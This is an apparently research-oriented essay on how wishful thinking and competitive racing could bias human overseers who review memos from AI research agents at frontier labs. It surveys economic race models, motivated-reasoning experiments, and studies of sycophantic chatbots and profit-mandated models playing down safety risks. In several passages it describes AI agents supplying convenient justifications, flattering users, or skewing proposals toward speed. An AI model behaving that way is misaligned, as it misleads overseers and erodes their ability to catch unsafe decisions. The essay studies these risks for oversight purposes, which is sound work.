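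In Bénabou's model, everyone on a joint project receives the same good or bad news about its value, then decides whether to keep working on it. A share α of each person's payoff depends on their own work and the rest on everyone else's. People also enjoy or dread what they expect to happen, and s is the weight given to these feelings. After bad news they can face it, or they can explain it away and later remember it as good, which takes mental effort m. They know they do this, so they partly discount their memories of good news. Bénabou leaves out private information and any advantage in doing what others do, so imitation can't account for the results.

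Whether denial spreads depends on whether carrying on after bad news hurts the others. In a sports team it usually helps. A player whose teammates ignore the odds has better prospects because of it, and can more easily afford to face the odds. In a bank filling up with bad loans, each colleague who looks away deepens the eventual loss, so the truth becomes more painful to look at and the next person is more likely to look away too. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". Shared realism and shared denial can both be stable, for the same people with the same news, when

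(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

where q is the chance of good news, and θH and θL are the values of the work after good and bad news.

In an example with invented values, good news has an 80% chance, the work is worth 1 after good news and −1 after bad, working subtracts 0.05 from the payoff, and denial subtracts nothing. A person whose payoff depends only on their own work accepts bad news unless they give anticipation slightly more weight than the outcome itself (s above 1.05). If only a fifth of the payoff depends on their own work, the group can settle into either realism or denial when s is between 0.18 and 0.25, and always ends in denial when s is above 0.25. Denial takes hold at lower values of s partly because each person bears less of the loss from their own mistake, and partly because everyone else's mistakes are now frightening.

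Managers affect their subordinates' fortunes more than their subordinates affect theirs, so attitudes to bad news mostly spread down a hierarchy. If the chief executive has decided that the shorter evaluation is good enough, the team lead may sincerely come to believe it. Bénabou expects collective denial mostly in ventures with new and complex technology, a profitable upside and an unlikely but disastrous downside, and among people who can't easily leave. That describes a frontier AI company fairly well, at least for staff with much of their wealth in its shares.

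Bénabou's evidence that such people believe what they say comes from finance. Mid-level managers who packaged mortgages for sale were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than lawyers or analysts outside the business, which would be odd if they knew the mortgages were bad. But this is one pattern in one industry, and Bénabou noted that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm.

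The model does not include AI. An AI agent could lower m, the cost of denial, because that cost includes the effort of finding reassuring evidence, which an agent can do quickly. With the values above, cutting m from 0.1 to zero lowers the point at which the group must end in denial from 0.35 to 0.25. An agent that summarised bad news clearly and kept bringing it up would raise m instead.

Bénabou also finds that, before any news arrives, members of a group at risk of harmful denial would all be better off protecting whoever might bring bad news. Once the bad news has arrived, they may all prefer not to listen. This is a reason to precommit early, while nobody yet knows which conclusion will be welcome.

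### Racing with accurate beliefs

If ρ or s is zero, the distortions in both models disappear and people return to the threshold that the stakes justify. Race models have no such parameter. Every company in them judges the danger correctly, yet some of these models still predict reckless speed.

The threshold for approving a speed proposal depends on whose losses the company counts and how much competition it faces. Suppose a missed danger does 9 units of harm to the world but only 3 to the company, and a rival's progress raises the company's loss due to a needless delay from 1 to 3. If the company counts only its own losses, the probability of safety it requires falls from 90% to 50%, even though nobody has misjudged anything.

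*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of such a race. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works without disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. It ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

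Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams reach a 50% risk of disaster and five teams reach 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and cuts it to 60% for five. In this setting the agent's memo amounts to an offer to trade a little safety for a higher score, and a rational overseer takes the trade until it stops paying.

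*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), by two University of Chicago researchers and a colleague at Vanderbilt University, models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide range of mental work, is very valuable, but a catastrophe ruins everyone. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Past a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but whether they also make it more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number.

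Firms may race towards something with a negative expected value "because other firms are racing," as Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In an invented example with two firms, success is worth 1 to the winner, catastrophe is worth −2 to every firm, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Winning the race then has an expected value of −0.5. A firm that stays out while its rival races still faces the catastrophe half the time, so it can expect −1. If it joins and wins half the races, it can expect −0.75. Joining is therefore better than staying out, though both firms would prefer that nobody raced.

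Making the catastrophe a hundred times worse in this example would not keep the firm out of the race, because the firm faces the same probability of catastrophe whether or not it joins. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion more generally. In its model, the shared loss cancels out of the condition that determines when each player deploys, so the size of the loss deters no one. An overseer could therefore be fully convinced by a vivid warning about how bad a disaster would be and still make the same decision. A warning that the company's own haste makes the disaster more likely has a better chance of changing that decision. In the example, the firm would stay out if joining raised the probability of catastrophe from 50% to above 60%.

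The University of Chicago article suggests that these incentives help explain why some company leaders warn of catastrophe while spending billions on the technology. Wishful thinking explains this behavior less well, since a wishful leader would tend to play down the danger. But wishful thinking could still affect smaller judgments. A chief executive can sincerely expect AI to be dangerous in general and still believe, without good reason, that this week's evaluation will find no problems.

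### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives figures for how far competition alone could move the threshold. Its model covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake, and finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize.

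Gan defines a lab's hurdle as the reduction in cumulative hazard that would make it accept one more month of delay. Cumulative hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period, so 1% a month for a year gives 0.12, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe. At the racing pace, the hurdle is 0.083. If the lab weren't competing for the prize, it would be only 0.0075, which reflects the lab's impatience and the part of the danger that falls on others. For a nine-day delay, the figures are about 0.025 and 0.002. An evaluation could therefore be easily worth running for a lab with no prize to win, but reduce the hazard by only a tenth of what the racing lab requires.

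In the illustrative scenario, the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that set the same research share for every lab, they would take 69 months and face a 4.1% chance. Requiring every lab to put a quarter of its computing power into safety research, with no limit on speed, would lower the chance only to 53.6%. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, because it audits safety but lets each company choose its pace.

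These numbers depend heavily on the model's inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to whatever value produces that share. Averaged over the order in which the causes are removed, the contest explains 65% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule in the main scenario, but only 44% if the danger at full speed is 25%.

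The method also can't separate competition from optimism. If real labs devote half their computing power to research partly because their leaders underestimate the danger, the calculation attributes that part to competition too. So 0.083 is best read as the hurdle that would explain the assumed behaviour if everyone were realistic about the danger.

A single company's restraint does some good in both this model and the Chicago one. Bueno de Mesquita's group finds that if one firm can credibly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's main scenario, rivals only partly match the slowdown, and with a different prize they might not slow down at all. If a company paused first to see who follows, as Irving proposes, the models give some reason to expect a partial response, but the company couldn't count on a full one.

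### When rational rivals slow down

Competition doesn't always lead to a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a pause to full speed. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm moving at full speed. A disaster can happen only when the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it ends both firms' profits. If the danger above the threshold is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is intermediate, the firms may either race or keep pace with the threshold. If it is high, keeping pace is the only equilibrium, even without a regulator or treaty.

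This result differs from the finding that a worse catastrophe deters nobody because here the leading firm's own speed creates the danger, so slowing down gives it some protection. Real companies are probably somewhere between the two cases. A company well in front has more influence over the danger than one of five close rivals, which can tell itself that the others would get there anyway.

Two tied firms at the safety threshold do better by pacing together than by racing together when the hazard is at least

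(1 − g)(α − β)

where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed, α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how fast it shrinks with its rival's. If joint progress at full speed would raise profits by 20% a year and safety moves at half of top speed, the cut-off is a hazard of 10% a year.

Near that cut-off, a little wishful thinking could do great harm by turning a stable mutual slowdown into a race. If the true hazard is 12% and hopeful executives put it at 8%, they will conclude that racing is better even with a rival who is willing to slow down. The same error would hardly matter if the firms were going to race anyway. The firms in the paper do not make this mistake.

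What companies know about each other also affects the risk, but the models disagree about how. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and maximum enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when each team knows its own capability, and stays at 67% when all capabilities are public. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) finds that rivals compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. On balance, public information is safer than private information except in races where small advantages decide the winner.

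In those models, each side chooses once. When companies can watch and respond to each other, it helps if they can see whether a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone reacts. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can't start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop if its rival had already stopped. If they find out slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

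In *Racing to Ruin*, trust matters as well as visibility. The paper also considers firms that suspect their rival may be the kind that never stops, whatever happens. When that suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are reasonable. When it is moderate, stopping at once and never stopping are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

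An AI research agent's memo could influence what an overseer expects competitors to do. The claim that a competitor will never slow down is easy to make, hard to check, and welcome to an overseer who already wants to start. If agents at two companies each persuade their overseers of it, both companies will race, which will make both memos look correct.

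## Experiments on how people judge welcome and unwelcome conclusions

The wishful-thinker model shows what would happen if hope distorted an overseer's beliefs, but not how large the distortion is in real people. Psychologists and economists have studied this by giving people welcome and unwelcome conclusions and comparing their reactions. Most of these experiments find a difference. Researchers still disagree about how much of it comes from wanting a conclusion and how much from already believing it.

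### The need for a reasonable justification

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) proposed that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that support that conclusion, and may combine them into a new theory. If the result seems sound, they accept it without noticing that their search was one-sided, but if they find too little support, they accept the unwelcome conclusion.

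In the experiments Kunda reviewed, motives changed people's judgments only to a limited extent. In a 1959 study, researchers had people describe a dull task as very enjoyable. Those people later rated the task 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with a typical rating of −0.45, so they liked it a little, but far less than they had said. In another study, Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong led extraverts and introverts to believe that one of the two traits was beneficial. Both groups rated themselves as more extraverted when they believed extraversion was the beneficial trait, but the extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did. People who were led to believe that introversion was desirable were also quicker to recall introverted things they had done.

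People who want to be accurate can still be swayed by wanting a particular answer. In a 1976 experiment, people watched a recorded discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to their expected date and remembered more about that person, but they also liked that person more than the other two. Kunda attributes the extra attention to wanting to judge the date accurately, and the extra liking to wanting to find the date likable.

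Kunda's account also suggests that an AI could make the problem worse. A team lead who wants to start on Monday, but can't think of a good reason to skip the evaluation, will probably wait. An agent can search every past evaluation, pick the most reassuring comparison and write it up in minutes. If agents supply justifications this easily, overseers may reach welcome conclusions they could not have justified alone.

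This is an inference from Kunda's theory, which is about justifications people build for themselves. Overseers might distrust a justification given to them, especially by a machine. An agent can find reasons against a welcome conclusion as easily as reasons for it, so the effect depends on what the overseer asks for and what the agent volunteers.

### Two studies of the death penalty

The best-known experiment in this field comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). According to Guess and Coppock's *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), the three psychologists surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong, consistent views on capital punishment, half for it and half against.

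Every student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared neighbouring states and the other compared murder rates over time, and the experimenters varied which method went with which conclusion. For each study, the students first saw only the result, then read about the methods, along with criticisms, and rated the study's quality from −8 to 8.

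Students who supported the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher for quality than the study that did not. Opponents rated the other study 1.8 points higher. Ratings of how convincing the studies were showed similar gaps. Both groups reported holding their original views more strongly after reading the mixed evidence, which is called attitude polarisation.

Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment online in 2014 with 118 people and found almost the same pattern of ratings. Their account also shows that readers' reactions to the unwelcome study changed as they learned more about it. The figures below are the readers' own estimates of how far that study had moved their belief that the death penalty deters murder, with positive numbers meaning a stronger belief.

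| Readers | Unwelcome study | After the result alone | After details and criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 | Found no deterrence | −0.9 | +0.7 |
| Opponents, 1979 | Found deterrence | +0.7 | −1.0 |
| Supporters, 2014 | Found no deterrence | −0.28 | +0.12 |
| Opponents, 2014 | Found deterrence | +0.19 | −1.26 |

When readers had only the result, their views moved slightly towards it. After reading the details and criticisms, they reported moving the other way. This fits Kunda's theory, because the criticisms gave readers a justification for dismissing the study. A serious flaw is a good reason to ignore a study, which would bring the reported change back to about zero. It is harder to justify believing in deterrence more after reading a flawed study against it.

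However, people are poor judges of how much their own views have changed. Several researchers have repeated the experiment and measured attitudes before and after the reading. According to Guess and Coppock, none of them found polarisation across the group. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that some individuals do polarise, but infrequently.

Guess and Coppock mainly criticise the original experiment for having no control group, since every student read both studies. In their own version, they randomly assigned nearly 700 people to read different combinations of studies for and against deterrence. On a seven-point scale, each study against deterrence lowered belief in it by 0.50 points among conservatives and 0.18 among liberals. Each study in favour raised it by 0.30 among liberals and 0.11 among conservatives, though the last figure is too uncertain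 to distinguish from zero. Both groups moved further in response to studies against their usual leaning, perhaps because they had more room to move in that direction.

In an experiment on the minimum wage, Democrats and Republicans both moved toward whatever evidence they saw, though each group moved slightly further when the evidence matched its usual leaning. Videos in favour of a higher minimum wage raised Democrats' preferred minimum by $1.51 and Republicans' by $0.80. Videos against it lowered their preferred minimums by $1.38 and $1.05 respectively. The cognitive scientist Seana Coulson and colleagues also found that people rated arguments according to their existing beliefs, yet updated those beliefs sensibly afterwards.

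People can therefore judge unwelcome evidence harshly and still shift their views towards it. In a company, the harsh judgment alone could cause trouble. A team lead might become slightly more worried after reading a memo that argues for waiting, but still send it back because it seems too weak to act on. In Guess and Coppock's experiment, people's positions on capital punishment also moved less than their beliefs about deterrence.

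Experiments consistently find that people rate information more harshly when its conclusion is unwelcome. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto, 2018) combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants in total. In each, people evaluated information that was as similar as possible except for which political side it favoured. The average bias towards their own side was modest, a correlation of about 0.25, and nearly the same for liberals and conservatives. If the bias is this similar on both sides in politics, it may well affect people who want AI development to slow down as much as those who want it to speed up.

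### Deciding when to stop checking

The team lead wants something to be true about a test result, so opinions about the death penalty are a poor comparison. *Motivated Skepticism* (Ditto and Lopez, 1992) reports a closer case. In one experiment, volunteers judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, most of it unflattering. Volunteers who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something good, while those who disliked him stopped after a few, according to Decision Science News.

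In another experiment, students tested their saliva for an enzyme deficiency that they believed could lead to disease. They dipped a strip of yellow paper in the saliva and waited to see whether it would turn green. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Ditto and Lopez told some students that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency.

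The students who believed they had the deficiency took longer to decide the test was finished and were more likely to test themselves again. In a follow-up, people with an unwelcome result rated the test as less accurate and listed more unusual recent events that might have affected it. The paper strip was the same in every case, so the two groups differed only in what they thought it meant.

A team lead who spends longer reviewing a memo that argues for waiting than one that argues for starting may be doing something similar. An observer might think both reviews were diligent, since the team lead asks sensible questions about the first memo and finds no errors in the second. The observer would see the bias only by comparing how long the reviews took.

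Other experiments showed the same difference in scrutiny. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, look harder for ways to refute them and judge them weaker. *Motivated Reasoning* (2000) describes two experiments in which researchers gave people a preference for a brand, then showed them a message for or against it. People processed the message more systematically when it went against their new preference.

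These results could mean that people are too hard on unwelcome arguments, too easy on welcome ones, or both. A comparison with neutral information can help tell which. Hagenbach and Saucet (2022) made this comparison in *Motivated Skepticism*, using disclosure games in which a sender who knows a fact decides how much of it to reveal. A sensible receiver is suspicious of a vague message, because a sender with good news would usually have been specific.

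Hagenbach and Saucet varied whether the fact was neutral or reflected on the receiver, and whether suspicion would lead to a pleasant or an unpleasant belief. Receivers were less suspicious than in the neutral setting when suspicion would have threatened their view of themselves, but no more suspicious when it would have flattered them. The bias in this experiment therefore came entirely from too little suspicion of welcome messages.

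The invented memo also did not mention that the four earlier models were smaller. If overseers behave like Hagenbach and Saucet's receivers, they will notice such omissions in most memos but miss them in the ones they like. A company would then need to scrutinize welcome memos more closely. Asking overseers to go easier on unwelcome ones would not help much.

### Auditors and their clients

Overseers are professionals, unlike the students judging an enzyme test, who have no training in the task. Auditors are a useful comparison because they must judge a company's accounts independently while the company pays for the audit, and because they face technical questions with more than one defensible answer.

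Kadous, Kennedy and Peecher (2003), in *The Effect of Quality Assessment and Directional Goal Commitment on Auditors' Assessment*, found that when auditors were committed to supporting a client's position, assessing the quality of the client's accounting methods first made them more likely to conclude that the client's preferred method was the most appropriate. Regulators had hoped that requiring auditors to assess quality, instead of only deciding whether the methods were acceptable, would make them less compliant.

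Kunda's theory may explain this. "Quality" is vague enough that an auditor can emphasise whichever features favour the client. The assessment then supplies justifications, as the criticisms did for readers of the death-penalty studies. An AI company could have the same problem if it required overseers to assess each memo in writing before approving it. The team lead might write a thoughtful page about the four matching verdicts and feel more confident about starting.

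An auditor who sides with a client might be biased, or might know better and say what the client wants to hear. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, tried to distinguish the two. They asked people to estimate a company's value, some as auditors for the buyer and others as auditors for the seller. The auditors gave a public valuation and a private one, and the experimenters rewarded them for accuracy in the private one.

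The sellers' auditors publicly valued the company more highly than the buyers' auditors did, as one would expect. Their private valuations differed in the same direction, even though the auditors had nothing to gain by skewing them. They had apparently come to believe their own side's case. If the same is true of overseers, asking for their honest opinion of a memo would not remove the bias, because they would sincerely hold the biased opinion.

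Pressure to agree may sometimes make people less willing to do so. Smith School of Business' *Auditors Dilemma* describes experiments in which German and American auditors who felt more pressure from a client were less willing to accept its aggressive accounting policy. The auditors who identified most with the client's interests were also the most sensitive to pressure. Auditors may resist obvious pressure because it reminds them that their independence is at stake. However, the experiments relied on the auditors' own reports of how much pressure they felt, and disliking the policy could have made them feel more pressured by the client's request.

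A friendly relationship with a client may be a greater risk to an auditor's judgment than pressure from the client. *How Better Client Service Performance Affects Auditors’ Willingness to Challenge Management’s Preferred* (2022) reports an experiment in which auditors who provided better service were less willing to challenge management's preferred accounting, at least when the experimenter presented good service as a sign of commitment. An AI research agent seldom pressures anyone, is polite and always available, and has usually just helped the overseer, so the overseer may have little reason to become defensive.

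### Advice from a machine

People might treat a machine's arguments differently from a colleague's. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2024) compared advice for and against people's financial interests. They asked 1,572 participants to roll a die in private and report the number. Higher numbers paid more, so participants could earn more by lying. Before reporting, some read advice encouraging honesty, some read advice encouraging dishonesty, and some read none. People wrote some of the advice, and an early language model wrote the rest.

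Advice to be dishonest increased dishonesty, but advice to be honest did not increase honesty, possibly because many participants were already honest. The AI's advice had about the same effect as the human advice, and it made no difference whether participants knew which they were reading.

Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to the test of two equally strong memos, one for starting and one for waiting. It also avoids a problem that affects most of the others. Advice about honesty contains no information about the roll of a die, so participants who lied could not have been responding to evidence about which number came up. However, they knew the number and chose to misreport it, which makes them more like a team lead who knowingly accepts a risk than one who comes to believe the risk is small.

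*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports an experiment in which 904 people in the Netherlands were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. It made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants and found no such pattern. They suggest that the civil servants were alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal in which the Dutch authorities used an algorithm that wrongly singled out families claiming childcare benefits.

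Chatbots can also adapt to the person they are talking to, unlike fixed advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic AI or one more willing to disagree.

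The people who talked to the sycophantic AI became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two AIs, so differences between the people can't explain the results. The higher ratings support the concern that training on overseers' approval would make agents more sycophantic.

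Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect on political beliefs in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with agreeable chatbots made participants' views more extreme and more certain. Participants also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. An overseer who judged bias the same way might therefore wrongly dismiss an agent that disagreed with them.

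Rathje and colleagues also separated the effects of the chatbots' facts and their validation. One-sided facts made people's views more extreme, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. If this applies to research memos, removing flattery from an agent's writing would not help much. The memo in the invented case contains only four accurate data points and a cost, with no flattery.

Neither experiment on sycophancy involved technical work, and people may be more willing to accept correction about a training run than about a quarrel with a friend. Participants also discussed their own actions or beliefs, so the chatbots had a lot of information about which answer would be welcome. An agent in a company would often have that information too, since it can read the schedule and the overseer's earlier messages.

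### The same pattern without any wishful thinking

The main objection to this research is that people may treat evidence differently because of what they already believe rather than what they want to be true. Someone with good reason to believe a claim should be more suspicious of a study that contradicts it. According to Kunda, critics made this argument in the 1970s about all the research on motivated reasoning at the time, and some psychologists concluded that no experiment could settle the matter.

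In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand revived the objection for modern studies of politics. In many of these studies, researchers change a report's conclusion and compare how people on the left and right rate it. But people on the two sides have different beliefs about the facts as well as different hopes. Changing the conclusion changes how well it fits both, so the researchers can't attribute the difference in ratings to hope alone.

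The size of this effect can be surprising. Suppose a team lead with no preference at all is 80% sure that a model is safe, and then sees the result of a quick test of unknown quality. There is an even chance that the test is reliable and always gives the right verdict, and an even chance that it is useless and its verdict is a coin toss. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, gives the chance that the test is reliable after each verdict:

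- After a verdict of "safe": (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 62%
- After a verdict of "dangerous": (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 29%

The team lead rates the same test as more than twice as likely to be reliable when it agrees with them, much as the Stanford students favoured studies that agreed with them. But the team lead still responds to the evidence. A "dangerous" verdict lowers their confidence that the model is safe from 80% to 57%, and a "safe" verdict raises it to 92%. If two separate tests of this kind disagree, their confidence returns to 80%. Guess and Coppock found a similar pattern, in which people rated unwelcome studies harshly but still moved somewhat towards their conclusions and did not polarise.

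These checks matter because intuition is a poor guide to what a rational person would do. Hahn and Harris (2014) compare claims of bias with the predictions of Bayes' theorem and discuss cases where those predictions differ from what the experimenters expected. A psychologist who assumes that unbiased readers would give both death-penalty studies the same rating will find bias even where there is none.

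Andrew Little's *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* (2025) shows that, in a common model of motivated reasoning, a person biased by hope reacts to new evidence exactly like an unbiased person who started with a different belief. Suppose one team lead has seen records that justify odds of 4:1 that an AI model is safe. Another has seen nothing that favours either answer, but hope multiplies their odds from 1:1 to 4:1, as in the wishful-thinker model. Both would then react to new evidence in the same way.

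If both see evidence that is three times as likely when the model is safe, both move to 12 to 1, or 92%. If they see equally strong evidence of danger, both move to 4 to 3, or 57%. They will agree about every memo, so the company can't tell which one is biased by comparing their reactions, however many memos they read. The company still has a reason to care, because only one of them has good grounds for confidence.

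The objection shows that many famous experiments are ambiguous, not that people are unbiased. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still lists the problem of telling motivated reasoning from other processes among the field's open questions. Both explanations can also be true at once. A team lead's 80% confidence that evaluations find nothing may come from an honest reading of the record, or from years of accepting welcome memos too easily. In the second case, even a rational response to today's memo would carry forward the effects of past wishful thinking.

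### Changing the stake and nothing else

An experimenter can separate the effect of hope from that of prior belief by randomly assigning which conclusion each person wants. The groups then start with the same beliefs on average, so a difference between them must come from what they want or from something else the assignment changed. Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree that this is needed, but argues that research on politics has yet to do it cleanly.

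The death-penalty experiment does not meet this standard, because the students arrived with their own opinions. The enzyme test comes closer, because Ditto and Lopez decided at random what an unchanged strip would mean. But most students had good reason to think they were healthy, so a diagnosis would have been surprising as well as unwelcome, and surprise alone could justify a second test.

Differing prior beliefs are a less likely explanation for the results of Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's valuation experiment, because the company was invented and people had no reason to disagree about it before they learned which side they were on. A seller's auditor might still have looked for strengths in the file because the role seemed to require it, rather than out of hope for a high price. For an AI company, this distinction may not matter much. An overseer who looks only for reasons to start the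 research because that seems to be the job will make the same mistakes as one who badly wants to start it.

Economists have found another way to remove the effect of prior beliefs. They first ask people for a number that they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. They then send a message saying the answer is higher or lower than that number, and ask how likely the message is to come from a truthful source. An unbiased person should trust both messages equally, just as a team lead who starts at 50% instead of 80% in the quick test calculation should think the test equally reliable whichever verdict it gives.

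In an experiment of this kind on topics including immigration, crime and climate change, people trusted the message more when it favoured their political side. This is some of the best evidence that motivated reasoning exists, because prior beliefs can't easily explain it. But the method probably misses some of the bias, because it treats the number someone gives at the start as an unbiased estimate, even if hope has already distorted it.

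To combine the two approaches, an AI company could give overseers equally strong memos for starting a run and for waiting for the evaluation, and randomly decide whether each memo concerned the overseer's own run or a similar run by another team. If overseers favored the memos for starting by the same amount in both cases, the likely cause would be a shared belief that the evaluation adds little. The company could then check that belief against past results. If they favored those memos only for their own runs, their stake in the runs would be the more likely cause.

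### How AI staff might differ

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, auditors, civil servants and members of the public. None of the samples consisted of AI laboratory staff, and whether they would be more or less biased is hard to guess. Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that motivated reasoning may be strongest when a conclusion matters to a person's identity, but say this needs more research. Someone who has spent a decade building AI systems probably has more at stake in a safety evaluation than a student has in a debate about the death penalty.

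Technical expertise might help, since experts can spot errors that others miss, but it could also make it easier to construct the kind of justification Kunda describes. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, remark that scientists, including political scientists like themselves, tend to accept results that confirm their hypotheses and look for flaws in results that don't. They offer this as an observation about their colleagues, not as a finding.

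The Dutch study is a reason not to assume that the results will transfer. Members of the public followed advice selectively, but civil servants facing the same kind of decision did not. If a recent scandal is what made the civil servants more careful, a company's own history could matter more than general facts about human psychology. A laboratory that had just had a serious accident might be very suspicious of a memo in favor of starting, but might approve the same memo two quiet years later.

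Overseers also work under different conditions from people in experiments. They can consult colleagues and take several days over a decision, and they may be held accountable for the result, all of which might make them more careful. But they may also read dozens of memos from the same agent, most of them correct. These experiments usually involve one short session, so they can't show whether overseers would learn to check memos with welcome conclusions or gradually stop reading them closely.

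## Tests of whether AI models argue for what their developer wants

An overseer who accepts weak arguments for welcome conclusions is at greater risk if the agents mostly argue for those conclusions. In the earlier example with 100 proposals in each direction, the overseer accepted 15 unsound proposals for speed. If the agent instead sent 180 proposals for speed and 20 for caution, and their quality stayed the same, the overseer would accept 27 unsound proposals for speed. The overseer would also receive only 10 sound proposals for caution and refuse seven of them.

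Researchers test whether a model favors what its developer wants by changing one thing, such as the model's instructions or a label on its data, and comparing the conclusions it reaches. These tests measure what models write, but none measures whether a human overseer agreed.

### Telling a model to maximise profit

In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) gave eight AI models the job of financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. In each of 3,600 trials, a model read one of three documents and reported to the finance chief and the board. Each document contained a possible safety problem and a company expert's plausible reason not to worry about it. In one, workplace incidents rose from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that the total was still below the threshold for telling the board. Another described a cluster of near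 misses on one shift, and the third described a product on the borderline between two hazard labels.

A third of the trials included no business objective. Another third included a paragraph that made profitability the model's primary objective and said the company would judge the model on "neither escalating routine variance nor failing to surface material risks". The rest used the same paragraph and added that raising an issue disrupts operations, while missing one can leave a hazard undetected and make it more expensive to fix. None of the instructions told the model to play down risks.

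| Outcome | No mandate | Profit mandate | Profit mandate with both costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended telling the board | 74.4% | 60.5% | 66.0% |
| Accepted the expert's reassurance, change from no mandate | – | +6.8 points | +5.4 points |
| Acknowledged the risk, then dismissed it on financial grounds | 6.4% | 11.9% | 11.2% |

With a mandate, the models also rated the same problems as less severe. They almost never chose "low" severity without a mandate (0.3%), but they did choose it under both mandates. Over 99% of their reasoning traces acknowledged the risks in every condition, so they had not overlooked them. But they used financial arguments differently. Without a mandate, they argued in 56% of traces that raising the issue would save money, and in 24% they used money as a reason to dismiss it. Under the plain profit mandate, the figures were 46% and 36%.

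Spelling out the harms of both errors restored about two-fifths of the lost warnings to the board, but made no clear difference to how often models accepted the expert's reassurance. That version also reminded models that warnings are disruptive, so it doesn't show what cautioning them only about missed risks would do.

So's follow-up with four models removed the sentence about how the company would judge the model and varied the objective. Telling models to maximise growth or efficiency made them accept reassurance 9.7 points more often, compared with 8.3 for profit. Asking for both profit and safety raised acceptance by 6.4 points, which narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Asking for safety alone changed acceptance by only 0.6 points.

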